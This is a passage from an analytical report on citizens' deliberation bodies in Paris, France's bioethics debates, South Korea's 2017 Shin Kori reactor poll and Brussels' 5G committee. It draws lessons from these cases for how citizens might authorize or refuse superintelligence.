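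The new council replaced the rules of procedure at its session of 15 to 18 July, within the six months the law allows. Conseil de Paris' *Compte rendu sommaire* (2026) records that the council accepted one of the sixteen amendments proposed by the group Nouveau Paris Populaire and two from the executive, then adopted the rules by a show of hands. It also voted 98 to 8 against a motion to recognise online petitions under the procedure that lets residents bring matters before the council.

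The summary record lists the amendments by number but does not reproduce the new rules, so it does not show whether the assembly kept its right to an annual bill. It is also unclear whether the city has drawn a fourth assembly. On the schedule of the previous two, a fourth would have started in autumn 2025, half a year before the election. The right appears to have come up for renewal once, under a friendly majority and with an uncertain result, and it has not yet been tested under a hostile majority.

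The new majority has not abandoned citizens' deliberation in general. According to Ville de Paris' *Suivez en direct le Conseil de Paris de juillet 2026* (2026), the July session opened with a three-hour debate on the findings of a citizens' convention about child protection and the school day. Child protection is one of Grégoire's stated priorities. The announcement doesn't connect the convention with the permanent assembly.

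The council's handling of the convention's proposals shows why the right to put a bill to it is useful. Nouveau Paris Populaire put forward a motion on carrying out "the recommendations" of the convention, and the council rejected it by 82 votes to 32. The council then passed the executive's alternative, whose title refers to carrying out "recommendations" of the convention, without "the". If the titles accurately reflect the texts, the executive kept the freedom to choose which recommendations to carry out.

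## France's bioethics law: a citizens' debate required before reform

Since 2011, French law has required a national public debate, including a panel of citizens, before any reform of the rules on matters such as embryo research, genetic testing and assisted reproduction. These rules determine what scientists and doctors may do with new technology, so they are closer to a decision on superintelligence than anything the assemblies in Paris or Ostbelgien have discussed. In 2013, however, parliament replaced a ban on embryo research with a system of permits without holding the debate first. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, upheld the change.

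France passed its first bioethics laws in 1994 and revised them in 2004, 2011 and 2021. Article 46 of the July 2011 law made a citizens' debate compulsory before reform. Vigné (2019), in *Synthèse générale des États généraux de la bioéthique 2018*, places this debate in a French tradition of "health democracy" that entered legislation with a 2002 law on patients' rights.

### What the code requires

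The rules are now in the Public Health Code. French Business Law's *Article L1412-1-1 of the French Public Health Code* gives the main article in English, as revised in 2021. The law requires the debate for any proposed reform that concerns ethical or social questions raised by advances in biology, medicine or health. The debate takes the form of "états généraux", named after the assemblies that French kings once summoned.

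The national ethics committee (CCNE), an independent advisory body with 45 appointed members from fields such as medicine, philosophy, law and religion, organises the debate. According to its report on the latest round, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), the 2021 law widened the committee's field to the health effects of advances in any other area of knowledge. A reform on medical AI would therefore probably need a debate, but a law on whether companies may build superintelligence would need one only if lawyers treated it as a question of health.

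The procedure has four steps:

1. CCNE consults the relevant parliamentary committees and OPECST, an office in which members of both chambers assess scientific and technological choices. They must consider whether the government should ask for help from the National Commission for Public Debate.
2. CCNE holds the états généraux, which must include "conferences of citizens". According to French Business Law's *Article L1412-3-1 of the French Public Health Code*, these citizens must represent society in all its diversity. They receive training, debate, and write an opinion and recommendations for publication. The experts involved must be independent and come from a range of disciplines and viewpoints.
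3. CCNE writes a report on the debate and presents it to OPECST.
4. OPECST assesses the report and highlights the science that people need to know to understand the reform.

Beyond this, neither Parliament nor the government has to debate the citizens' recommendations, vote on them or explain why it rejects them. In Ostbelgien, by contrast, a committee must give reasons for each rejection. Even OPECST's assessment can focus more on procedure than on substance. After a debate on the end of life, for example, the office evaluated the conditions in which the debate had taken place, according to the title of its report as given in AP-HP's *Rapport sur l'évaluation, prévue par l'article L. 1412-1-1* (2015).

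The code also leaves the citizens' conferences largely undefined. It sets no minimum number of members and does not require that they be chosen by lottery or that they discuss the most controversial part of the reform. CCNE could therefore meet the requirement by convening a small panel on a minor question.

Even if nobody proposes a reform, CCNE must hold états généraux at least once every five years. The last two rounds took place in 2018 and 2026, eight years apart. CCNE may have counted from the law of August 2021, which would put the 2026 round on time. But the article sets no starting point for the five years and no penalty for a late round.

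### The 2018 round and the law of 2021

The 2018 round was the first to precede a general revision of the law since the debate became compulsory. About 21,000 people attended some 270 regional events, and the public left around 65,000 comments on a website. CCNE aimed to inform, listen and debate, according to Taboulet (2019).

A 22-member citizens' committee wrote opinions on genetic testing and the end of life. Most members favoured legalising assisted suicide and euthanasia. The law of August 2021 did not cover the end of life. When CCNE planned the 2026 round, it left the subject off the agenda because parliament was still considering separate legislation.

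The first article of the 2021 law made the best-known change, opening assisted reproduction to female couples and single women. Previously, it was allowed only to treat a couple's infertility or prevent the transmission of a serious disease. The debate probably didn't cause this change, since Emmanuel Macron had supported it in his 2017 presidential campaign and CCNE had endorsed it that June, months before the debate began.

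After the round, CCNE also recommended offering genetic screening before conception to everyone of childbearing age. Parliament did not adopt this, and France still reserves the screening for people with a relevant family history. Parliament passed the reform that already had strong political support before the debate, so it is difficult to show that the participants changed what parliament did.

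The views people expressed in 2018 influenced the next round. They had asked for clearer information and worried about losing human contact in health care. CCNE says it paid particular attention to both points in 2026, when it expanded its public information and added themes on the health system.

### What citizens discussed in 2026

CCNE chose ten themes for the 2026 round, which ran from 21 January to 25 May. Seven were established topics: genetics, reproduction, neuroscience, stem cells and organoids (miniature organ-like tissues grown in a laboratory), organ donation, digital technology and AI in health, and the environment. The other three were restraint in medicine, prevention, and health in France's overseas territories.

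Sixteen regional ethics forums held about 330 events with roughly 20,000 participants. CCNE held 118 hearings with organisations and received more than 350 written contributions. Around a thousand experts attended seminars closed to the public.

Nearly half of the hearings with organisations dealt with reproduction, compared with only 41 of the 258 regional events that had written summaries. The most common theme at the regional events was restraint in medicine, with 50 events. The difference does not prove that the public cared less about reproduction, because the forums chose the themes of their own events and depended on which experts were available.

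The citizens' committee had 30 members aged 21 to 78, drawn by lot from volunteers. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an advisory assembly that represents employers, unions and associations, ran it on CCNE's behalf. The members met for nine days between February and April to answer two questions they had not chosen. One was whether France should allow people to buy genetic tests without a prescription, for medical purposes or to learn about their origins. The other was how far doctors should go in treating patients. The committee was not asked about reproduction, the subject organisations raised most often.

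On genetic tests, 28 members took a position:

| Option | Members in favour |
|---|---|
| Allow tests about origins, but keep the ban on medical tests without a prescription | 20 |
| Keep both bans | 5 |
| Allow both | 3 |

Under the majority's conditions, the state would have to certify the companies, and the companies would have to store the data in the European Union. Customers would take the test at a pharmacy or approved laboratory, show identification and pay the full cost. The members noted that people already get around the ban and that the authorities do not apply the penalties, so they wanted France to block the websites of companies selling medical tests and to penalise advertising.

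Each of the three groups wrote its own statement, and the committee then adopted the whole opinion unanimously. This format would suit an authorization better than a consensus text because officials can see how many members supported each option, what conditions the majority attached and why the others disagreed. The opinion also shows that a panel can say whether something should be permitted and work out the conditions in the same process.

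CESE, which organised the committee, published its own opinion on genetic tests in the same month and reached the same main conclusion, including that customers should pay. An independent guarantor oversaw the committee, and nothing suggests that CESE steered it. But the agreement between the two opinions would be stronger evidence if the organiser had held no position on the issue.

On the second question, the members asked for more prevention and more attention to patients' quality of life, even if that sometimes meant less treatment. They also wanted legal controls on AI in medicine and enough human contact alongside it. A government could accept most of these general principles without changing a specific law.

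CCNE openly acknowledges the round's weaknesses. The organisers recruited the committee from people who had already shown an interest in public participation, and only 14 per cent of those they emailed replied. None of the 30 members came from the overseas territories, although health there was one of the ten themes. At the regional events, 32 per cent of participants were students, mostly in health subjects. Nearly all the events took place in towns, although about a third of the population lives in rural areas.

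For these reasons, CCNE says the results do not express the will of the French people. It also wanted to collect people's arguments, including those of minorities, rather than find out whether most people were for or against a given proposal. That is reasonable preparation for drafting a law, but citizens deciding whether to authorize superintelligence would need to give a yes-or-no answer.

The citizens' views also pass through CCNE before legislators start work. In December 2026 CCNE published its own conclusions as Opinion 153 and called them a "compass" for the next bioethics law. The opinion's subjects include egg freezing, surrogacy and wider testing of embryos, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Autoconservation ovocytaire, DPI-A, GPA…*. CCNE published the citizens' full text with its June report, so readers can compare the two. The government's bill may or may not follow the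 committee's majority on genetic tests.

### Embryo research without a debate

The 2011 law kept a 2004 rule that banned research on human embryos but allowed exceptions. About a year later, Senator Jacques Mézard proposed replacing the ban with a system of permits. The Senate passed his bill on 4 December 2012. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Conseil constitutionnel valide le texte autorisant la recherche sur l'embryon* reports that the government supported it. The National Assembly approved it by 314 votes to 223 on 16 July 2013.

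Under the new law, nobody may carry out research on human embryos or embryonic stem cells without permission from the Agence de la biomédecine, a public agency. AP-HP's *Loi n° 2013-715 du 6 août 2013* lists the four conditions for granting it:

- the research is scientifically relevant;
- it has a medical purpose;
- given current knowledge, nobody could do it without embryos or embryonic stem cells;
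- it respects the ethical principles that apply to such research.

The earlier rules had required research to be likely to produce major medical progress, and had required express proof that no other method could achieve the intended result. Parliament therefore removed the general ban and also made permits easier to obtain. A law on superintelligence would face the same risk if it required citizens' consent to end a prohibition but not to relax the conditions for an agency to grant exceptions.

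Opponents said parliament had skipped a compulsory step. The deputy François Vannson pointed out in a written question to the health minister (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 21019*) that the bill altered a central provision of the bioethics law without the required debate, only a year after that law took effect. Parliament knew about the rule. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2013) shows that on the morning of 20 March 2013 a committee examined the embryo bill, then discussed a letter from the CCNE's president about holding états généraux on assisted reproduction.

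In response to a similar complaint, the government said that many debates had preceded the law and that both chambers had then discussed it. This was partly true, since citizens had discussed embryo research at états généraux before the 2011 revision. But the code requires a debate before each reform, and discussion among legislators does not replace a citizens' conference.

### Why the Constitutional Council upheld the law

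In France, 60 members of either chamber can ask the Constitutional Council to review a law before it takes effect. Opposition deputies did so on 18 July, among them Jean Leonetti, who had steered the 2011 bioethics law through the Assembly. The deputies argued that the majority had abused procedure by using a member's bill to evade the debate requirement. They also challenged the law's content, mainly on grounds of human dignity.

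The Conseil constitutionnel rejected every complaint on 1 August. Its *Décision n° 2013-674 DC* (2013) addresses the missing debate in a single paragraph, giving two reasons that would each need a different remedy.

The first concerns who introduced the bill. French lawyers call a government bill a "projet de loi" and a member's bill a "proposition de loi". The bioethics rule uses "projet de réforme", which in ordinary French could cover a reform proposed by anyone, but the Council described the rule as applying to government bills and didn't explain why. On that reading, a government can avoid the debate by supporting a bill from a friendly member of parliament. The sponsors of Ostbelgien's decree similarly used a members' proposal to avoid review by Belgium's Council of State.

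Parliament could have closed this gap when it revised the article in 2021. It added the reference to the National Commission for Public Debate and required CCNE to lead public debates every year, but it kept the phrase "projet de réforme".

The Constitutional Council also noted that the debate requirement has only the force of a statute. Article 39 of the constitution gives both the prime minister and members of parliament the right to propose laws. Nothing in the constitution or in an organic law prevented parliament from considering and adopting this bill, so the complaint failed "in any event". (An organic law is a special statute that implements part of the constitution and ranks above ordinary legislation.)

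Those last words suggest that the deputies would have lost even if the rule had covered members' bills. The decision does not address government bills that skip the debate, but the same reasoning should apply to them. The Council reviews a new law against higher-ranking rules, which do not include older statutes. If two statutes of equal rank conflict, the later one normally prevails.

An ordinary statute therefore cannot force a later legislature to consult citizens before passing another. Parliament doesn't even have to repeal the requirement first. The French parliament left the debate rule unchanged and passed the embryo law anyway, whereas Mongolia's parliament amended its procedure before it acted in August 2022.

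### What it would take to bind a later parliament

The system for challenging the law otherwise worked well. The deputies knew about the missing debate, had the right to go to the Council and received a decision in two weeks, but they had no rule that the Council could enforce against parliament.

Such a rule would need to be in the constitution, or in an organic law that the constitution specifically allowed for it. To amend the constitution, both chambers usually have to pass the same text, which then needs approval in a referendum or by three-fifths of the votes cast in a joint session. The rule would also have to cover bills from any source and make a law invalid if the debate had not taken place. Placing the rule above ordinary law would not have been enough in 2013, because the Council could still have decided that a rule on government bills didn't apply to Mézard's bill.

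A serious democratic objection to this is that a procedure adopted by one majority shouldn't stop the next from carrying out its policy. The 2012 elections had given France a new majority, and the country had argued about embryo research for more than a decade. The objection is strong against a rule that lets citizens veto a law, but weaker against one that only requires a debate. The 2026 round took about four months, and parliament spent nine months on the embryo bill. A debate would have delayed the new majority but left it free to pass the same law.

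The statute is also more useful than the 2013 case suggests. CCNE held a full round of debate before the general revision of 2021 and another before the revision now in preparation. Governments seem willing to follow the procedure when they plan a broad reform and have time for public discussion. The procedure failed in 2013, when a majority wanted one specific change and already had the votes. A legislature might act the same way if it wanted to permit superintelligence quickly.

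## South Korea's 2017 poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors

In 2017 the South Korean government stopped work on two partly built nuclear reactors and asked a random sample of citizens to debate whether to finish them, though no law required it to. It restarted construction after 59.5 per cent said yes. Asking citizens to authorize superintelligence would involve much the same sequence of a pause, a deliberation and a decision.

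### A pledge, a pause and a temporary committee

Moon Jae-in won the presidency in May 2017 after promising to cancel Shin Kori 5 and 6, two 1,400-megawatt reactors near the southeastern city of Busan. The nuclear regulator had approved them a year earlier. When construction stopped, the project was 29.5 per cent complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to NEI Magazine.

In office, Moon offered a public deliberation on the two reactors instead of cancelling them outright, but he did not offer one on the rest of his nuclear policy. The government had already decided to build no more reactors, stop extending the lives of old ones and reach zero nuclear power around 2080, as the committee's chair, Kim Ji-hyung (2017), explained in *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문*.

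According to *신고리 5,6호기 건설 중단부터 건설 재개 결정까지* (2017), a day-by-day chronology from the pro-construction side, the cabinet's decision to hold a deliberation became public on 27 June. Two days later, the industry ministry wrote to Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-controlled company building the reactors, to ask for its cooperation. KHNP agreed to suspend work for three months, at an expected cost of about 100 billion won ($88 million) (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*). The government could stop the project with a letter because it controlled the company. Private AI developers would have much less reason to comply, so a pause on superintelligence would need a legal prohibition.

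The Public Deliberation Committee also had a weak legal basis. The prime minister created it on 17 July through Directive No. 690, an executive order, and it ceased to exist once it announced the result. It had a chair and eight members, two each from the humanities and social sciences, science and technology, survey statistics, and conflict management.

Supporters of the reactors refused to accept that the deliberation had any legal basis, while opponents sued to cancel the construction permit, according to an editorial in Segye Ilbo (2017). The committee still reported on time, and construction resumed despite the lawsuit. The committee was probably harder to attack because it only made a recommendation and the cabinet made the decision. A directive would be a far weaker foundation for a body that could forbid the government to act.

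### Choosing 500 people

The committee describes its sampling in *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017), its final report. Between 25 August and early September, interviewers telephoned Korean citizens aged 19 or over. They reached 39,919 people, and 20,006 completed the survey. Of these, 5,981 were willing to join the deliberation.

The committee sorted the volunteers into 30 groups by sex, age and opinion on the two reactors (resume, halt or undecided), then drew 500 people in proportion. The participants therefore started with the same split of views on Shin Kori as the 20,006 respondents, so neither side could win by volunteering in larger numbers. Of those drawn, 478 attended an orientation day on 16 September, and 471 completed the process.

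The participants differed from the full survey sample on nuclear policy in general. In the first survey, 45.6 per cent of those who later took part wanted the country to reduce nuclear power, compared with 39.2 per cent of all respondents. This was probably mainly because the participants were more likely to have an opinion.

They then studied at home for about four weeks, using a briefing book (70 pages, according to Participedia), six online lectures and a website where experts from both sides answered questions. The final session ran from the evening of Friday 13 October to Sunday afternoon and included about 13 hours of presentations, small-group discussion and questions to experts. The two camps took turns speaking first. Saturday covered the general arguments and safety, and Sunday covered economics and closing statements.

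### Two rival authors for one briefing

In Mongolia, critics accused the organisers of writing a one-sided booklet. The Korean committee tried to avoid this by having each camp write its own case under a common table of contents. Each side would then check the other's draft for errors, and any objection they could not settle would appear as a note.

The arrangement nearly collapsed. According to the chronology, the anti-construction side rewrote more than 40 per cent of its text after the checking began, and the committee refused to accept the changes. On 13 September the anti-construction side announced a boycott, accusing the committee of bias. The committee reversed its decision the next day, and an economist presented the case against construction at the orientation on 16 September as planned. The pro-construction side accepted the new text a few days later, under protest.

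When the book came out on 28 September, the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that its opponents had accepted only two of its 19 objections and added notes for five. It said the other twelve statements were false but remained in the book as fact. The society was a party to the dispute, so its count of errors needs some caution. But the late publication was a problem, since participants had only 15 days with the book before the final session, including a long national holiday.

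When opposing camps write a briefing together, each can make its best case, which an official booklet may not allow. Each can also delay the process by walking out. If companies and their critics wrote a briefing on superintelligence this way, whichever side preferred the status quo would gain from delay.

### How opinion moved

The committee surveyed the participants three more times. The second survey, at the orientation, did not ask whether to finish the reactors. The others did:

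| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, August to September | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, start of the final session | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
| Fourth, end of the final session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, with no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

The deliberation mainly helped undecided people make up their minds. In the committee's first survey, 57 per cent of people with an opinion already wanted to resume construction, only 2.5 points below the final result. Just 7.5 per cent of participants switched sides, and the undecided split 55 to 45 in favour of resuming. Newspapers treated the final 19-point gap as a surprise because ordinary polls, unlike the committee's survey, had shown a close race.

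Participants in their twenties (including 19-year-olds) changed the most. More than half started undecided, and the group's support for resuming construction rose from 17.9 to 56.8 per cent. People in their forties were the only age group with a final majority for halting.

Two days before the final session, the committee had published a rule for interpreting the result. If the gap between the sides exceeded the margin of error, the committee would recommend what the majority wanted. If the gap fell within the margin, the committee would base its recommendation on wider evidence, such as the trend across the surveys and the participants' other answers.

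Setting the rule in advance made it harder to explain away an unwelcome answer, but in a close vote nine appointed people would have made the decision. The rule was also ambiguous about which margin of error applied. The margin was 3.6 points either way for each side's share, but 7.2 points for the gap between them, because the shares add up to 100. A result of 52 to 48 would have passed the test at 3.6 points and failed it at 7.2. The actual gap was 19 points, so nobody had to settle which number applied. For superintelligence, a simpler rule would leave the prohibition in place unless support for lifting it reached a stated percentage.

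### Two majorities with little overlap

The final survey also asked about nuclear power in general. A majority of 53.2 per cent wanted to reduce it, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at the same level and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. The committee therefore recommended that the government finish the two reactors and reduce nuclear power over time. It added measures that participants had asked for, including stricter safety standards, more investment in renewable energy and a plan for spent fuel.

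The first two recommendations, to resume construction and to reduce nuclear power, each had majority support, but only about 19 per cent of participants held both views. That group was 32.2 per cent of those who wanted to resume construction. Most of those who wanted to reduce nuclear power had wanted to stop construction. The apparent compromise therefore lacked majority support, and the committee never asked participants to vote on it.

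Seoul Shinmun criticised the second question in an editorial, arguing that the committee had gone beyond its task and given participants a psychological way out, since they could approve the reactors and still register unease about nuclear power. When Kim Ji-hyung announced the result a day earlier, he said the committee could not avoid the wider phase-out because the nuclear industry had made it part of its case for the reactors. That is a reasonable defence of asking the question, but a weaker defence of turning the answer into a national policy recommendation after a weekend spent mostly on two reactors.

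Citizens considering superintelligence could also give answers that seem to conflict. A majority might support a particular project while another majority opposes the technology in general, leaving officials to choose which answer to emphasise. This is another reason to have citizens vote on the text of the permission itself.

### Why the government complied

Moon had promised to respect whatever the committee recommended, Aju Daily reported. According to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he said after the result that the government would resume construction quickly, and he asked people who had supported his pledge to accept the outcome. The cabinet confirmed the decision on 24 October, four days after the committee reported.

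The promise was easy to check because it concerned one action at a known site, with a deadline of about three months. Breaking it would have been embarrassing, especially after such a clear result. The result was also harder to defy because 93.2 per cent of participants said they would respect it even if they disagreed.

But Moon could accept either result. A vote to halt construction would have fulfilled his pledge, and the vote to resume gave him a respectable reason to abandon it and avoid a large loss. Dong-A Ilbo remarked in an editorial that the result had eased the burden of breaking the promise. The recommendation to reduce nuclear power also supported the rest of his policy, which he kept.

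This makes the case weaker evidence for voluntary commitments than it first appears. A government whose economic plans depended on superintelligence would face a much harder choice if citizens refused to authorize it. It could promise in advance to respect their answer, but only the political consequences of breaking that promise would deter it from doing so.

### Objections to the process

Kim Gil-soo of Jeonbuk National University found that the deliberation was relatively short and its subject narrow. The committee's main evidence in reply is a test of eight factual questions, on which participants averaged 2.8 correct answers at the orientation, 4.8 after studying at home and 6.0 at the end. The improvement was large, but the questions covered facts such as how many reactors the country had and where the two new ones stood. The scores show that people read the material, but they are weak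 evidence of how well people weighed a small chance of a severe accident.

Kim Gil-soo also argued that the money already spent pushed participants towards resuming construction. Some of this pressure was legitimate, because finishing a reactor that is 30 per cent complete costs less than starting a new one. The rest came from the poll's timing. If the government had asked before the first 1.6 trillion won was spent, participants could have judged the reactors on their merits. By the same reasoning, citizens would be freer to refuse superintelligence before companies had built the data centres for it.

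Each camp thought the other had an unfair advantage. Environmental groups called the process a tilted playing field because the public had heard mostly favourable information about nuclear power for decades. Kim Gil-soo makes the related point that the committee treated the two sides the same regardless of where they started. Supporters of the reactors objected to the government's conduct. Munhwa Ilbo complained in an editorial that the presidential office had put an anti-nuclear video on its website and that officials had removed older material promoting nuclear power.

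On 20 September the committee asked ministries to stop KHNP and state research institutes from campaigning for the reactors, and to investigate reports that KHNP had handed out goods. On 2 October it decided that researchers at those institutes could still speak as experts, because it found no law against this and wanted participants to hear from knowledgeable people. The committee could probably achieve no more than equal time in the hall. It could not undo years of advertising or the signal the president sent by stopping construction before the deliberation began.

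Some participants also felt vulnerable. One, writing in Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다* (2017), recalled riding the bus to the orientation past pro-construction demonstrators and wondering whether they would take revenge if the group voted to halt construction.

### Neighbours, the young and elected politicians

People living beside the reactors would bear more of the risk than anyone else, but they had no guaranteed seats. On 6 September the committee refused to give them extra weight, saying this would damage the survey's credibility. The committee held a public debate in Ulsan, where the reactors are, and planned to show participants video of local residents.

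Giving local residents extra weight would probably not have changed the result. In the region that includes Busan and Ulsan, 64.7 per cent of participants voted to resume construction, more than in the country as a whole, and some residents near the site had demonstrated in favour of resuming. But this region has several million people, so its average is weak evidence of opinion in the nearest villages. Many supporters also stood to gain jobs or compensation from the project, while people a little further away shared the danger without the benefits.

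Nobody under 19 could take part, although the reactors have a design life of 60 years. The committee organised a separate debate for young people and showed some of it at the final session. Since participants in their twenties voted to resume construction, slightly younger people might well have done the same. Nobody can ask the future generations who will have to manage the spent fuel. Superintelligence raises the same problem on a larger scale, and it would also affect people in other countries, whom the Korean sample left out too.

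The sharpest criticism was about responsibility. *Munhwa Ilbo* accused the government of hiding behind a committee with no legal status and leaving a complex technical matter to 471 amateurs, and *Chosun Ilbo* asked whether a poll could solve a difficult mathematics problem. That comparison is poor because, although engineers can estimate the probability of an accident, whether a society should accept that probability for cheaper electricity is a question of values. *Kyunghyang Shinmun* argued that ordinary citizens who had listened to experts could judge better than experts tied to a group's interests.

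The complaint about politicians is harder to answer. The cabinet remained legally responsible because it signed the decision, but Moon could credit the citizens with it, and voters who disliked the outcome had nobody to punish at the next election. *JoongAng Ilbo* made a good case for asking citizens anyway, arguing that winning an election does not mean the public has approved every item in the manifesto. Many of Moon's voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the two reactors.

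### What later governments kept

The committee hoped that decisions reached in this way would outlast a change of government unless circumstances changed greatly, and the decision on the two reactors did. The reactors, now called Saeul 3 and 4, are due for completion in the first halves of 2027 and 2028, according to *원전 공론화 파행… 바늘 허리에 실 매려다, 꼬여버린 시간표* (Kim Kyu-nam, 2026). KHNP has run a citizens' group since 2018 to monitor their construction.

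South Korea later stopped following the recommendation to reduce nuclear power. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, revived Shin Hanul 3 and 4, two reactors that Moon had stopped at the design stage, and his government approved the start of groundwork (World Nuclear News, *Site work for Shin Hanul 3 and 4 set to start*). Regulators later cleared Kori 2 to run beyond its original permit. The national electricity plan for 2024 to 2038 added two large reactors, and in June 2026 KHNP chose Yeongdeok on the east coast as their site (World Nuclear News, *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build*, 2026).

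None of this broke a law. The recommendation had no date or target, and no institution was left to defend it because the committee had dissolved the day after it reported. By contrast, the decision to finish the reactors soon became expensive to reverse, and the next government wanted more nuclear power anyway.

Governments kept using the method. In 2020 a review committee consulted the country on spent nuclear fuel and residents near the Wolseong plant on extra storage there. The committee reported 81.4 per cent local support, but anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had excluded people in neighbouring Ulsan, according to Asia Economy's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"*.

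In October 2026 President Lee Jae-myung, from the same party as Moon, opened a new deliberation on nuclear power's role in the next electricity plan. It brings 300 citizens together for three days, from 11 to 13 December, and the results are only for reference. The committee decided to ask them for upper and lower limits on nuclear power's share of electricity instead of a yes or no, according to *원전 비중 ‘몇 %가 적정?’… 상·하한 범위 시민이 정한다* (Kim Eun-jae, 2026). A range gives planners more information than a yes-or-no vote but also leaves them more discretion.

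Jin Sang-hyun (2026), in *문재인 정부는 지워도, '민의'는 부정하지 말아야 할 공론화*, accuses Lee of using 300 new people to overturn what 471 participants decided in 2017. He argues that because reactors last 60 years, a country should not reconsider them with every two-year plan. The government can fairly answer that circumstances have changed. In August 2026 its planners forecast far higher electricity demand for 2040, mainly from chip factories and data centres. The 2017 participants could not have considered this demand, and the authority of their decision should not last forever. But no rule specifies how long such a result stands or what justifies asking again, so the government of the day decides both.

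On 23 November the three pro-expansion experts on the new committee's panel suspended their participation because the committee would not ask citizens for 2050 figures. One of them, Chung Bum-jin, had presented the case for construction at the 2017 orientation. Without them, the first public debate became a briefing at which neutral experts summarised both positions. Kim Kyu-nam reported on 3 December that it was unclear whether experts from either camp would attend the citizens' session.

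## What the cases share, where they differ, and the case for and against binding powers

The five main cases differ in almost every legal feature, but in all of them politicians could still act without the citizens' agreement.

| | Mongolia | Ostbelgien | Paris | France (bioethics) | South Korea (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Two ordinary statutes | Regional decree | City council resolution and rules of procedure | Ordinary statute | Prime minister's directive |
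| Trigger | An amendment to any of four constitutional provisions | Five assemblies in each parliamentary term | A right to one bill a year | A proposed reform, or five years without one | The government's choice |
| Who sets the question | Parliament | Citizens' council, with at least one topic from parliament's shortlist | Assembly, from the executive's shortlist | National ethics committee | Government |
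| Who controls the information | A council that parliament appoints | Citizens' council | Assembly and city officials | Ethics committee | Both camps, under a neutral committee |
| Effect of the result | Parliament must take up a change that citizens support; rejection has no effect | Politicians must give reasons for rejections | City council must vote | Publication, with no duty to respond | A recommendation the president had promised to respect |
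| Ways to avoid the rule | Amend other provisions, or rewrite the procedure | Cut the budget | Leave the subject off the shortlist, or drop the right from new rules | Use a member's bill, or simply pass a later statute | Don't ask |
| What happened | Polls in 2017 and 2023, none before the 2022 amendment | Seven assemblies and modest policy changes | At least two bills passed | Debates in 2018 and 2026, none before the 2013 embryo law | Construction resumed |

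A scheme's legal strength does not reliably predict whether politicians follow it. South Korea's deliberation had the weakest legal basis, yet the government did what the citizens recommended on the two reactors. France required a debate by statute, but two years later parliament passed the embryo law without one. The Korean government had made a public promise and could accept either answer, whereas the French majority already had a bill it wanted to pass.

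Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but when the Mongolian parliament went ahead without consulting citizens in 2022, it was in much the same position as the French parliament in 2013.

### Control of the question

Whoever sets the question decides which plans the citizens can reject. The South Korean government asked citizens about two reactors but not about its decision to phase out nuclear power. France's citizens' committee of 2026 had no say on reproduction. In Paris, citizens can force a vote on their own bill, but they have chosen its subject from a list the executive wrote.

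This control often matters more than whether the answer is binding, because even a binding answer applies only to the question asked. If that question is minor, a refusal stops nothing important. An advisory refusal on a major question can be very awkward for a government, as it would have been in South Korea if Moon had wanted to restart construction and the citizens had said no. Wording matters for the same reason. Participants in Mongolia had endorsed the broad phrase "capacity to represent citizens", which helped officials when they wanted a larger parliament in 2023.

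Controlling the question doesn't guarantee politicians the result they want. In 2017, participants in Mongolia rejected one of the ruling party's own proposals. Citizens who control the question don't necessarily get results either, since Ostbelgien's council has had the most freedom over its topics but its assemblies can still only advise.

### Could any of these bodies stop a government?

None of these bodies could authorize superintelligence. A law might stop a government if it has not consulted the citizens, or if it has consulted them and they have refused.

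Mongolia comes closest in the first situation, since amending one of the four listed provisions without a poll would break the procedure law. But it is hard to see who would enforce that law, because in 2022 parliament took away the Constitutional Court's power to review amendments. In France, the Constitutional Council has ruled that a missing debate does not invalidate a law.

In the second situation, none of the five schemes gives a refusal legal force. If the Korean participants had voted to halt construction, the cabinet could have restarted it the next day. If the Paris assembly declines to propose a bill, the executive can propose its own. Carnegie UK (2026) calls Ostbelgien's citizens' council the region's third fundamental democratic institution, alongside the parliament and the executive, but the council cannot block either body's decisions.

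The one binding refusal in these laws belongs to the whole electorate, in Mongolia's referendums on constitutional amendments.

### Brussels: two votes on 5G

The Brussels regional parliament has given citizens seats beside legislators, but not an equal vote. In December 2019 it changed its rules to allow "deliberative committees" of 15 members of parliament and 45 residents drawn by lot. Sixty members voted for the change and 25 abstained, according to Reuchamps, in *Belgium’s experiment in permanent forms of deliberative democracy*. The city's French-speaking parliament, which handles matters such as culture and education, adopted the same system with 12 members and 36 residents.

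Each committee spends four days hearing experts, talking in small mixed groups and writing recommendations. The two groups then vote separately on each recommendation:

1. The citizens vote in secret, which protects them from outside pressure. Their vote is advisory.
2. The members of parliament vote in public. A recommendation passes if an absolute majority of them supports it.

The separation exists because the Belgian constitution gives elected members the last word. According to *An incredible instrument*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies, the designers tried to reduce the inequality by having the citizens vote first and by requiring legislators to give reasons when they abstain on or vote against a recommendation that most of the citizens support.

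This duty is more personal than the one in Ostbelgien, where a committee responds as a group. It also applies during the vote, in front of the citizens, instead of months later. Afterwards, the parliamentary committee for the subject must publicly report what it has done with the recommendations and why. Reuchamps gives the deadline as six months, and the German article says nine.

The first committee, in 2021, dealt with the rollout of 5G mobile networks. Stoops, a Brussels politician, told The Brussels Times (*Brussels first citizens' committee to tackle 5G issue*) that parliament would have to follow up on the suggestions or justify not doing so. But the parliament does not let these committees take yes-or-no questions, so the citizens could discuss how to introduce 5G without being able to refuse it.

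The choice of 5G as a topic also drew criticism. The French-speaking Green party, Ecolo, had proposed the committees and belonged to the governing coalition, and 5G was unpopular with its voters. *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (Simon and Vrydagh, 2023) reports that journalists and other politicians accused Ecolo of using the citizens to escape responsibility for the rollout. A duty to justify departures from the citizens' advice does not prevent this, because a government that wants to share the blame for a decision has no reason to depart from the advice.

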